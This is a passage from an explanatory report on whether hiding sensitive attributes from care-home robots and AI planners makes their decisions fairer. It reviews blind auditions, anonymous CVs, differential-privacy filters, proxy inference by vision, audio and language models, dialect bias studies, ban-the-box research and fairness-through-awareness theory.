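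Goldin and Rouse analysed audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds. Many musicians had auditioned more than once, so the researchers could compare the same person's results with and without a screen. The screen made women more likely to advance from preliminary rounds when no semifinal followed, and much more likely to win the final. The researchers estimated that blind auditions explained about a third of the rise in women's share of new hires. They also warned that some estimates had large standard errors and that one persistent effect ran in the opposite direction.

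Goldin and Rouse were less cautious in an earlier version of the study, a 1997 working paper, where they put the increase in certain preliminary rounds at 50 per cent and the increase in the final at "severalfold". *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a later critique, quotes the study's own finding that women were about 5 percentage points more likely than men to be hired in completely blind auditions, and about 1 point more likely across all rounds. Neither result was statistically significant. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) reports a complaint that nobody could tell how Goldin and Rouse had arrived at 50 per cent. Goldin answered that the figure came only from people who had auditioned both blind and non-blind, and applied only to certain stages. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman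 as saying that the objections were not new and that Goldin and Rouse had been fairly clear about the limitations.

The data are probably too noisy to show whether screens got more women hired. Few settings suit withholding the attribute better than an audition, because the committee can hear nearly everything it needs to judge.

A job application leaves more to interpretation. In 2009 the French public employment service invited firms with more than fifty employees to receive anonymous CVs, and 62 per cent accepted. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated the scheme by random assignment. For some vacancies the service removed each applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age and family details, and for the others it sent ordinary CVs. The study's minority group consisted of immigrants, children of immigrants and people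 living in deprived neighbourhoods.

In France, minority applicants did worse when their CVs were anonymous. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that the gap in interview rates between them and other applicants grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, and that the gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. A minority applicant's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other applicants' chances rose from one in eight to one in six, according to The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*.

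The firms that volunteered were already more likely than the others to interview minority applicants, and they tended to overlook gaps in those applicants' work histories. Once names and addresses were removed, the firms could no longer tell which applicants to make this allowance for. France abandoned the policy in 2015, although J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* points out that a compulsory scheme might have had quite different results, because it would have included firms less favorable to minority applicants.

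A pilot in Helsinki gives that suggestion some support. The city anonymised applications for some job titles and not for others, and Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, found that anonymisation led the city to hire more applicants with foreign names. It had no effect on wages or on how long people stayed, so it does not seem to have matched people to jobs less well. Kanninen and colleagues conclude that anonymisation can work at least when managers cannot choose whether to take part. Announcing the anonymisation also brought in more applications, chiefly from women.

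Other results are also mixed. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* covers trials in seven countries and concludes that hiding identity can widen access to jobs but cannot prevent every form of discrimination. In the experiment reported in *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions*, employers judged candidates by performance targets the candidates had set for themselves. Women were more likely to get the job when employers knew their gender, apparently because employers could then allow for differences in self-promotion. In a field study of peer review described in UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review*, anonymity narrowed the gap for Asian first authors, but women and early-career applicants scored slightly worse. Both effects were far smaller than the disagreement between individual reviewers.

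Hiding an attribute helps people if the decision-maker would have held it against them, but harms them if the decision-maker would have used it to make allowances. A robot's planner might rate a Muslim resident as less trustworthy because of her religion, but it might also use her religion to explain behavior that otherwise looks bad. If she returns her lunch untouched every day during Ramadan, a robot without information about the fast could report that she has stopped eating. The work-history gap in the French case posed the same problem. A care home can run the planner with and without the attribute before deciding whether to withhold it, whereas the French employment service could not tell in advance how each firm would treat a name.

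### Adding noise instead of deleting

Withholding need not be all or nothing. Liu and colleagues, whose robot sent every confidential document to Mary's office and none to Tom's, propose a filter that sometimes replaces the attribute with a false value before the planner receives it. The strength of the filter follows from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much an output can reveal about an input. In their version, a filter M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two attribute values a and a′ and any set S of possible outputs,

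P(M(a) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(a′) in S) + δ.

When δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one value of the attribute as under another. Suppose the attribute has two values, and the filter passes on the true value with probability p and the false value otherwise. The ratio is then p/(1 − p), so ε = ln(p/(1 − p)). With ε = ln 3, or about 1.10, the planner receives the true value three times out of four. With ε = 0, the value it receives is as random as a coin toss, which amounts to full withholding. As ε grows, the filter comes closer to giving full access.

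To measure fairness, Liu and colleagues choose a function g for the benefit or burden that a decision brings someone, such as having to handle a document. They compare its expected value for people who have the same X but different attributes:

L = ln of the largest value, over all x, a and a′, of E[g | x, a] ÷ E[g | x, a′].

L is zero if the attribute makes no difference, and grows with the worst disparity. They prove that

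L ≤ ε + ln(1 + (K·D + δγ)/τ).

Here K is how strongly the value of a given decision depends on the recipient's attribute, D is the greatest distance between two attribute values, γ is the highest possible g and τ is the lowest expected g. If a decision is worth the same to everyone and δ is zero, the second term vanishes and L ≤ ε. The designer can then cap the disparity by choosing ε, without retraining the model or knowing how it is biased.

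Suppose a care-home robot asks residents to help lay the tables, and on any given day it asks a woman with probability 90 per cent and a man with probability 10 per cent. L is ln 9, or 2.20. Now add noise with ε = ln 3. The planner receives "woman" for an actual woman three times in four, so it asks her with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

For a man the figure is 0.30. L falls to ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, which is below the limit of 1.10. The robot is much fairer than before, but it still asks women more than twice as often as men, and only ε = 0 would guarantee equality.

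The office errand took place in a stored three-dimensional scan of a building. Software planned a route to each of the two offices, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or o1 then chose between them using the maps and the filtered profiles. Liu and colleagues ran 50 trials at each noise level. With all three models, more noise brought the choices closer to an even split. A second test had the models decide the order of parcel deliveries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini delivered first to the customer who rarely complained, while o1 delivered first to the frequent complainer. Noise made the waiting times more even in this test too.

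The noise in the errand was weaker than a single value of ε suggests, because the filter randomised name, age and race separately. If each reported value is true three times in four, a complete profile is 27 times as likely to come from its real owner as from someone who differs in all three respects. The ε for the whole profile is then 3 ln 3, or about 3.30. The methods section also states ε as p/(1 − p), omitting the logarithm that the definition requires, which would give 3 for each attribute instead of 1.10.

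The errand is an easy case, too. The offices were equally far away and the model had to choose one, so any consistent way of breaking the tie would give one person all the work. Deleting the profiles might not have helped, since a model that always picks the first office on the list would still overload whoever sits there. Noise did help, but alternating between the two offices would have been a simpler fix.

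The filter's effect also depends on which information it changes. Liu and colleagues found that noise on X, such as the type of document, did not reliably improve fairness, and they constructed a case in which it reduced fairness. Suppose a care-home robot helps women first in the morning and men first in the afternoon, and works equally often at both times, so that it is fair over the day. If a filter reports "morning" 80 per cent of the time, whether through a fault or to protect privacy, the robot will help women first in 80 per cent of cases and men first in 20 per cent.

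### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that X and A are independent, meaning that nothing else the robot receives gives a clue to the attribute. The proof needs this only to move from L, which compares people with the same X, to a second measure, which compares whole groups. Without independence, L can be zero while the groups fare very differently. Suppose nine in ten Muslim residents and one in ten other residents have a prayer mat in their room, and the robot takes 20 minutes to answer a call from a room with a mat and 2 minutes otherwise. Residents with the same kind of room wait equally long, so L is zero even if the planner never receives anyone's religion. But Muslims wait 18.2 minutes on average and others 3.8. Liu and colleagues call the assumption mild and suggest transforming X to remove the correlation, but in a furnished bedroom X contains many such clues.

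A different problem arises when the robot needs the attribute to do its job. The woman who fasts during Ramadan also needs a halal meal after sunset. If the planner chooses the meal by the religion it receives, then with ε = ln 3 it brings her the wrong one a quarter of the time, or on seven or eight evenings in a 30-day month. A neighbour who can eat either meal would not be harmed by the same mistake.

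The noise has made the robot less fair by Liu and colleagues' own measure. Suppose g is 1 if a resident can eat the meal and 0 if not. Without noise, both residents always get something they can eat, and L is zero. With ε = ln 3, her expected g drops to 0.75 while his stays at 1, so L rises to 0.29. With a coin toss, L rises to 0.69. The theorem still holds, because the limit L ≤ ε applies only when a decision is worth the same to everyone, and only one of these residents can eat pork.

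There is also no good time to draw the noise. If the filter draws it afresh each evening, a robot that keeps a record will, after a few weeks, have "Muslim" in about three quarters of a Muslim resident's entries, which reveals the resident's religion. If the filter draws it once and keeps the result, one in four of the residents who need halal food will never get it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strong privacy can make a robot worse at tasks that require group-specific information, such as those involving clinical issues. The same problem can arise when a robot helps a resident to dress. If the filter reports one time in four that a man who uses a wheelchair can stand, the robot may try to pull him to his feet.

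## How a withheld attribute comes back

Deleting an attribute or adding noise to it leaves a robot's other clues in place. A robot that is never told a resident's religion still hears her name and phone calls, sees her clothes and notices when she sends her lunch back. Voice, dialect, gait, routines and household objects can all be proxies for a withheld attribute. Most are weak on their own, but a robot that works with the same people for months collects many of them.

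### How weak cues add up

The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as common the cue is among people with the attribute as among people without it. Bayes' rule shows how cues combine. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent cue multiplies them:

odds after the cues = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3.

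Suppose 5 per cent of residents are Muslim. The odds that a new resident is Muslim are then 5 to 95, or 1/19. Her first name is four times as common among Muslims as among other residents, which raises the odds to 4/19 and the probability to 17 per cent. She turns down a pork dish, which Muslims do five times as often as other residents, and the probability rises to 51 per cent. Then she greets a visitor with a phrase that Muslims use six times as often, which raises the odds to 120/19 and the probability to 86 per cent. The greeting alone, the strongest of the three cues, would have raised the probability only to 24 per cent.

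The calculation assumes that the cues are independent within each group, but often they are not. A resident may have kept both a name and a greeting from a family religion they gave up long ago. If the greeting added nothing once the name was known, the probability would stay at 51 per cent, and software that multiplied all three ratios would greatly overestimate it. Even when 86 per cent is right, one in seven residents who show all three cues is not Muslim.

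Cues can also reveal who someone is, and anyone who then looks the person up in the staff files has every attribute at once. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, cite a finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87 per cent of the US population. When they had vision-language models rate the privacy risk of 6,736 images, even the leading models systematically underestimated risks that came from a combination of harmless-looking details. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on such a model to decide which details are safe to pass on.

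### What models can tell from video

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, measured how much vision-language models can infer from everyday personal videos. They collected 508 clips that 58 people in China had published online, and asked seven models for seven facts about the person who made each clip. Sixty people, with an average age of 23, each answered the same questions about ten clips. Both the models and the people could answer "unknown".

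The table gives the percentage of correct answers among those given, with the percentage of "unknown" answers in brackets. Qwen-VL-Plus received the full video, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet received single frames.

| Attribute | Human guessers | Qwen-VL-Plus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67 (0) | 75 (18) | 88 (86) |
| Age group | 56 (0) | 39 (4) | 66 (77) |
| Education | 38 (0) | 41 (5) | 46 (80) |
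| Monthly income | 23 (0) | 26 (5) | 17 (85) |
| Occupation | 30 (0) | 35 (8) | 40 (74) |
| Place of residence | 31 (33) | 16 (5) | 24 (80) |

Zhang and colleagues call the models' ability superhuman, but the highest scores came from models that declined most of the questions. GPT-4o-mini answered "unknown" for 96.5 per cent of clips and named the right occupation in 77 per cent of the rest, more than twice the human rate. Qwen-VL-Plus, which usually gave an answer, was slightly better than people on some attributes and much worse on age and place of residence. Still, a model that is right when it does answer is a risk in a care home, because a robot that sees a resident every day has many chances to observe something revealing.

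The benchmark did not cover religion, disability or race, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does cover race, but it mainly concerns the person wearing a camera rather than the people being filmed, so it is more relevant to a nurse with smart glasses than to a resident in front of a robot. From the wearer's own footage, the best models without special training identified the wearer's gender in 73 per cent of videos, race in 65 per cent and age group in 80 per cent. A baseline using only how common each group was would have scored 61, 54 and 79 per cent, so the footage added almost nothing for age.

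Li and colleagues also ran the models on footage of the same people filmed from an outside viewpoint, which is closer to what a robot sees. The best scores were 92 per cent for gender, 72 for race and 82 for age. Annotators had labelled the people from this same footage, so a correct answer matches how a person looks to others.

### What voice and dialect give away

A robot that turns speech into text before planning discards the sound of the voice but keeps the speaker's grammar and vocabulary. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether grammar and vocabulary are enough to trigger racial prejudice. The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, and in standard American English.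 One set contained 2,019 tweets, each in both dialects with the same meaning. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what a person who says such a thing tends to be like, and compared the probabilities of different adjectives.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five language models. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4 favoured words such as "passionate" and "intelligent". When given only text in African American English, its top words included "suspicious" and "aggressive". In imaginary trials where a short text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of those who used the dialect and 22.8 per cent of the others. Larger models understood the dialect better but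 were more prejudiced against its speakers. Training with human feedback improved what models wrote about African Americans but had no clear effect on what they associated with the dialect. Withholding race would not have helped, because the models were never told it in the dialect tests.

Newer models show the same tendency, though its size depends on the test. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, had ten open models judge speakers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were on average about 17 per cent more likely for African American English than for the same statement in standard English. This effect is small, only modestly larger than the differences the method produced between people who like red and people who like blue. The models chose different words for speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, above all "foreign" for a neighbour.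 *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) extends the finding to German, which matters for the German care homes that already use talking robots.

The effect grows when a model compares people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects was larger when the models rated the two versions of a tweet together than when they rated each one alone. A care robot makes such a comparison whenever two residents call at once and it must decide whom to help first.

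Models that process sound directly, without a transcript, also receive cues from the speaker's voice. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026), Holtermann, Bui and colleagues gave eight such models 1,370 recordings in which men and women spoke the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the job associated with men were 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. When the model received the words as text with a man's or woman's name attached, the ratio was about 1.3. Accent can also affect the quality of help. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), answers to women with Eastern European accents averaged 3.15 for helpfulness, compared with 3.62 for women with southern British accents.

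### Whether the model uses what it could work out

An attribute is recoverable if a classifier could infer it from the information a model holds, and it is used if it changes what the model does. Any clear picture of a resident makes her gender recoverable, but a planner that only needs to steer around her may never use it. Recoverability therefore doesn't prove discrimination, but it means that withholding the attribute can't guarantee against it. The privacy problem also remains, because a thief who copies the data can run a classifier that the care home never would.

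Researchers test whether a withheld attribute can be recovered by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the numbers inside the model. If the probe succeeds, the model still contains the information. Abdullah and Orji cite experiments by Himelstein and colleagues on ten language models, in which biased preferences about demographic groups were distinguishable inside the models before they produced any output. Safety training had suppressed these preferences in the models' output but had not removed them.

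Researchers have to change something and observe the result to find out whether a model uses an attribute. The dialect and voice studies changed the input while keeping its meaning fixed. This shows that the cue matters, but not necessarily that the model inferred race or gender from it. Abdullah and Orji found that Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which looks more like a failure to process unfamiliar text than a stereotype about Nigerians. Hofmann and colleagues checked for this and concluded that their results could not be explained by a general bias against dialects or against non-standard spelling and grammar.

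In a more direct test, called activation replacement, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the attribute, copies some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other, and checks whether the decision changes. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this test to gender bias. The test requires access to the model's internals, which a care home that rents a commercial model does not have.

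Asking a model is not a reliable way to test whether or how it can infer a withheld attribute. Zhang and colleagues had the models in their video benchmark name the objects behind each guess, then hid those objects and asked again. For gender, the objects the models named were largely the ones that affected their guesses. For some other attributes the match was weak, and mobile phones, which the models often cited as evidence, made their guesses worse. GPT-4o Audio always declined to state a speaker's gender because of a built-in safeguard, so its refusals don't show that the information was missing.

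Models differ in how much a speaker's gender affects their answers. Holtermann and colleagues found that, among the seven audio models that would name a speaker's gender, the more accurate ones also stereotyped more. Llama-Omni was right only 36 per cent of the time and showed no significant stereotyping. But in *VoiceBBQ* (2025), which used different questions, the speaker's gender significantly changed Llama-Omni's answers, while Qwen2-Audio's barely changed. A model that cannot reliably name an attribute may still react to it, so a care home would need to test the robot on the decisions it will make.

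### What filters remove and what they cost

In the *HABIT* experiment, blurring faces made almost no difference to how well a robot worked alongside people, but blurring also hides little. The *EgoPrivacy* footage mostly left out the camera wearer's face and body, yet models could still often identify the wearer's gender, and their attention concentrated on the hands. Reducing people to outlines still shows how they move, and *Should they?* (2023) describes systems that recognise gender from moving silhouettes. Blurring faces also leaves prayer mats and wheelchairs visible, and these can reveal religion or disability. In *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 17 people in China, participants who blurred their own videos doubted that this would stop an advanced model.

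Low-resolution sensors remove more information. Computer-vision researchers have recognised people's activities in video of only 16 by 12 pixels. If such a picture covers a room four metres wide, each pixel spans 25 centimetres. That may be enough to notice that someone is lying on the floor, but a hand is smaller than one pixel, so a robot could not safely help anyone into a sleeve. When driving down a corridor, it might also miss a walking stick. Any filter that hides the stick because it is a proxy for disability also hides an object the robot must not knock over. Person detectors already miss some groups more often than others, so the care home would also have to check whether a coarser picture widens that gap.

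The simplest filter for sound is a transcript. It removes pitch and accent, but also the tone from which a robot might recognise that a resident is frightened or in pain. It also depends on speech recognition, which can fail for a man who speaks slowly after a stroke. Holtermann and colleagues instead lowered the highest-pitched eighth of the voices to match the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose adjectives associated with women for 47.1 per cent of the altered voices and 46.6 per cent of the naturally low ones, and no significant difference remained in any model. The researchers did not test whether the models still understood and answered as well.

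Engineers can also try to erase an attribute inside the model. Write the model's internal description of a scene as a list of numbers, h. If a probe can read off religion by measuring how far h points in some direction v, where v has length 1, subtracting that part removes what the probe was reading:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a more general version that prevents every linear classifier, one that only takes weighted sums, from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess, while changing h as little as possible. More complicated classifiers and the model's own later layers may still recover the attribute. To erase religion, the engineers need examples labelled by religion, and the guarantee covers only data that resemble those examples.

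How much an erasure harms the robot's other abilities depends on what else shares the erased direction. A model's representation of "wheelchair user" probably overlaps with its representation of the wheelchair, including the footrests that the robot's base must not catch. Erasing religion might make the robot worse at recognising a headscarf, which it needs to handle correctly when helping a woman dress. Engineers would have to repeat the safety tests after every erasure.

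Kondapally and colleagues retrained a model to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same scores, instead of editing its internal state. This reduced the gap between dialects for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but did not do so consistently when it compared them side by side.

### Told, overheard or guessed

A resident may tell a robot that she is Muslim, or the robot may overhear a nurse mention it or guess it from her appearance and habits. A filter that blocks one of these routes may leave the others open.

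Disclosure is usually the most accurate source, but it can go out of date, and a resident with dementia may not remember what she has disclosed. Overheard information may be just as accurate, but the resident did not choose to give it and may not know that the robot has it. The robot can also attach it to the wrong person or misinterpret it. If a nurse says "she's fasting" in a shared room, the robot has to work out which resident the nurse means and whether the reason is Ramadan or a blood test.

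The resident has even less control when the robot guesses an attribute, and many people object to such guesses. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 44 per cent said they would avoid a voice system that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43 per cent were strongly concerned, compared with 8 per cent of daily users. Many care-home residents have probably never used one, although older respondents were less worried than younger ones.

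A model can behave differently depending on whether a user states an attribute or the user's speech suggests it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who stated that they were Black with users whose request contained features of African American English. The two open models they tested refused more often when the user stated an identity, and almost never when only the dialect suggested it. The answers to dialect users were also less sanitized, particularly on politics and religion. The researchers created the dialect prompts with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results. Even so, a care home that tests a robot only with stated attributes could miss how it treats people whose speech suggests them.

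Guesses also go wrong more often for some people than for others. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial services that classify gender from photographs. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, reproduce the results for four of them. On average, the services misclassified 1.7 per cent of women and 2.4 per cent of men, but 12.7 per cent of trans women and 29.5 per cent of trans men. They never classified non-binary people correctly, because they had no category for them. CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019) gives an error rate of more than a third for transgender people, but of these four services only Amazon's was wrong that often, and only for trans men. Quaresmini and Zanotti also cite a 2018 study in which the error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8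 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

Those services are old, and newer models score well on simpler tests. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), every model agreed with human annotators about a person's gender more than 94 per cent of the time. But the annotators also judged by appearance. If they and the model both take a trans man for a woman, the test counts the model's answer as correct, so a high score does not show that the problem has gone away.

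Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the classifier, as they would correct a person who used the wrong pronoun. This works only if the robot reveals its guess. A resident can object when the robot calls him "she", but not when an unspoken guess affects which activities it offers him. Unspoken guesses also make a rule against inference hard to enforce.

### When a guess replaces the missing fact

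"Ban the box" laws in the United States show what can happen when a decision-maker loses a fact it used to rely on. They forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job application forms, where applicants with a record used to tick a box. The laws were meant to help people with convictions, and many supporters hoped they would help Black men in particular, who are more likely to have a conviction.

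Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws barred them from asking about criminal records on application forms. The applicants were young men with names typical of either Black or white Americans, and some had a conviction. At companies that removed the question, white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 per cent more after it. The employers apparently began using race to guess who had a record, and Black applicants without convictions could no longer show on the form that they had none.

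Evidence on actual employment is less clear. Doleac and Hansen (2020) estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser later corrected errors in the list of laws and found a similar effect in one national survey but no significant effect in a larger one. The callback experiment is stronger evidence about how employers choose, because applicants differed only in what their applications said, but it covers just two places and the first stage of hiring.

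A robot has no reason of its own to want the missing fact. But its planner runs on a model trained to predict, and good predictions use whatever the cues imply. If a model has learned how people with and without an attribute are usually treated, its prediction without the attribute is the average of the two, weighted by how probable the attribute is:

P(action | cues) = P(action | cues, has it) × P(has it | cues) + P(action | cues, lacks it) × P(lacks it | cues).

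Suppose that during Ramadan a planner with access to religion would skip the lunch visit with probability 0.9 for a Muslim resident and 0.1 for anyone else. Now withhold religion, but leave the three cues that made it 86 per cent likely. The planner skips lunch with probability

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.79.

Little has changed for a fasting Muslim who shows those cues. A patient who wears a headscarf because of chemotherapy, and whose other habits add up to equally strong evidence, now misses lunch about eight days in ten, up from one in ten. She is in the same position as the Black applicant without a conviction. A fasting Muslim who shows none of the cues gets an unwanted tray almost every day.

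The available results conflict on whether real planners behave like this. Korpan found that GPT-4o imagined an old person when nobody had described the recipient of care, which suggests that models do fill gaps with a guess. If guessing were the whole problem, supplying the truth should fix it, as it did for applicants who could show a clean record. Consistent with this, GPT-4 used more flattering adjectives for people explicitly described as African American. But Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, so the label seems to have added to the stereotype instead of replacing it.

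A care home could run its own version of the callback experiment before residents meet the robot. It would give the planner the same request with and without the cues, and with the true attribute either stated or withheld. If the cues change the decision only when the attribute is withheld, the planner is inferring the attribute from them, and disclosure would help residents for whom the inference is wrong. If the cues change the decision even when the attribute is stated, the planner is responding to the cues themselves, and neither withholding the attribute nor disclosing it will stop that.

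## When treating everyone alike is unfair

If a filter did remove all information about a resident's disability, including every proxy for it, the robot would have to treat him like everyone else. That does no harm if his disability doesn't affect what he needs, but it can be unfair if it does. Several of the best-known papers on algorithmic fairness reject blindness to such traits for this reason.

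### One wait for a hundred residents

A care-home robot asks a question and, if it hears no answer, repeats it after a fixed wait. If it repeats the question too early, it talks over a resident who was about to speak. If it repeats it too late, someone who didn't hear the first time sits in silence. Suppose the right wait is 5 seconds for 90 residents and 15 seconds for the other ten, most of whom have had a stroke. The robot must use a single wait of w seconds for everyone, and its engineers count each second too long or too short as one second of error. For any w between 5 and 15, the total is

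90(w − 5) + 10(15 − w) = 80w − 300.

The total error grows as w rises above 5 seconds. It is also larger below 5 seconds, where the wait is too short for everyone, so the best single wait is 5 seconds. The total error is then 100 seconds, all of it from the ten slow speakers, whom the robot interrupts 10 seconds too early. This can happen even if nobody dislikes them, because a rule that minimises total error sets the wait to suit the majority. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, but it raises the best wait only to 6 seconds.

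The home could instead set the wait to 15 seconds for everyone. That is the best choice if a second of interruption is more than nine times as bad as a second of needless silence. It may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a pause, and it requires no information about anyone. Other accommodations have no setting that suits everyone. For example, a robot that had to follow the same order of steps when helping everyone into their trousers would fail either the wheelchair user or the residents who can stand.

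Now suppose the robot learns which twelve residents have a recorded speech impairment. Eight of them need 15 seconds and four need only 5. Among the 88 others, two need 15 seconds. If the robot waits 15 seconds for the twelve and 5 seconds for everyone else, the total error falls from 100 to 60 seconds. The four quick speakers with a recorded impairment account for 40 of those seconds, and the two slow speakers without one account for the other 20.

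Timing each resident's own pauses would work even better, and the robot would not need to know the diagnosis. But a filter strict enough to remove every proxy for the diagnosis would also remove the record of pauses.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a fair program treats two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which the program gives person x each possible outcome. Let d(x, y) be how much two people differ for the purposes of the task, from 0 to 1. For every pair of people, the program must satisfy

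D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the statistical distance, half the sum of the differences in probability across all outcomes.

If the robot gives the long wait to a slow speaker with probability 0.9 and to his neighbour with probability 0.1, D is 0.8. The condition allows this only if the distance between the two men is at least 0.8 for timing questions. For deciding who gets the newspaper first, the distance between them should be near zero, so their chances must be nearly equal. The "awareness" in the title is knowledge of these distances.

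The condition limits how differently a program may treat people, but it never requires different treatment. Dwork and colleagues point out that a program that treats everyone identically always satisfies it, so the robot could wait 5 seconds for everybody and pass. Different treatment comes from the second part of their method, which selects the program with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. The slow speakers get their 15 seconds if the loss counts residents' interrupted answers heavily enough, but not if it counts only the robot's working time.

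They argue against blindness because the same evidence can mean different things in different groups. They imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An employer who doesn't know this and recruits economists may hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the minority's best people. In the care home, five seconds of silence usually means a resident didn't hear the question, but from a man who speaks slowly after a stroke, it usually means an answer is coming. A planner without information about the stroke has to interpret both silences the same way.

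The weak point is the distance d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, with the public free to dispute it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) objects that even writing down a suitable distance could be infeasible for a large population. A home with 100 residents has 4,950 pairs of residents to compare for each task. A simple rule, such as comparing how long people usually take to answer, covers all the pairs, but only for one task. Somebody has to find a separate rule for meals, dressing and everything else the robot does.

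Dwork and colleagues also distrust the company that wants to classify people. In their scheme, a trusted party holds the personal data and does the classifying, while the company only states which outcomes it prefers. Under such a scheme, the care home would keep the medical facts and set the waiting time, and the robot's manufacturer would never receive those facts. Their case for awareness is therefore compatible with withholding the attribute from the planner, as long as someone trustworthy uses it.

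### What a fair decision-maker gains from the attribute

Economists have made a more general case against hiding group membership from algorithms. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) separate predicting what will happen from deciding what to do about it. They argue that the prediction should use all available information, including race, and that a preference for fairness should change only the decision, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. In their example of college admissions, including race could make the results fairer and more efficient.

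The underlying reason is simple. Anyone who has the attribute A can still choose to ignore it, so every rule open to a blind decision-maker is also open to one who has A. If W measures how good the results are by the decision-maker's own standards, and X is all the other information, then

best W using X and A ≥ best W using X alone.

The fall in error from 100 to 60 seconds is an example of this. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) show in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* that this holds however much extra weight W gives to a disadvantaged group, and even when past records are biased, as long as they contain some useful information. Ignoring the attribute can hurt people in every group. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a race-blind diabetes model that would steer some Asian, Black and Hispanic patients away from useful screening and some white patients towards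 screening they don't need.

The argument assumes that the decision-maker has fair aims and that everyone agrees on which outcome matters. Rambachan and colleagues mention a health-care algorithm that produced large racial disparities because its designers trained it to predict the cost of treating patients instead of their health. A robot tuned to finish its rounds quickly would have a similar fault, and information about who speaks slowly would only help it skip those people.

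The first assumption may also be false for a language model. It has learned to continue text and follow instructions, which doesn't guarantee that it picks the best rule by the care home's standards. In the tests by Azeem and colleagues, for example, Mistral favoured giving the heavy box to the disabled person. Suppose that a planner responds to "speech impairment" by giving up after 2 seconds. The error is then 116 seconds in total for the twelve residents with that label and still 20 seconds for the two slow speakers without it. That adds up to 136 seconds, which is worse than the 100 seconds a robot without the information would have caused.

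Rambachan and colleagues also consider decision-makers who may want to discriminate. Each extra fact about applicants helps an employer predict who will do well, but it also helps a prejudiced employer screen out a group. A regulator cannot see which is happening when a person makes the decision, so it makes sense to forbid the direct use of race or gender. If the employer uses an algorithm and discloses its data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can check all of them, and the best policy in their model is to allow any characteristic that improves the prediction.

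This second result assumes that groups do not differ on average after accounting for the other observed characteristics, which is doubtful where a disability itself changes what someone needs. It also requires far more disclosure than a care home usually gets when it rents a commercial language model. A timer with two settings is much easier to inspect. The economists' argument therefore supports passing information about a speech impairment to the timer more strongly than it supports putting that information in the planner's prompt.

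### Blind models that aim for equal outcomes

Developers sometimes use an attribute such as gender during training to push a program towards equal outcomes for each group, then withhold it when the program makes decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods disparate learning processes and shows that they work through proxies for the attribute.

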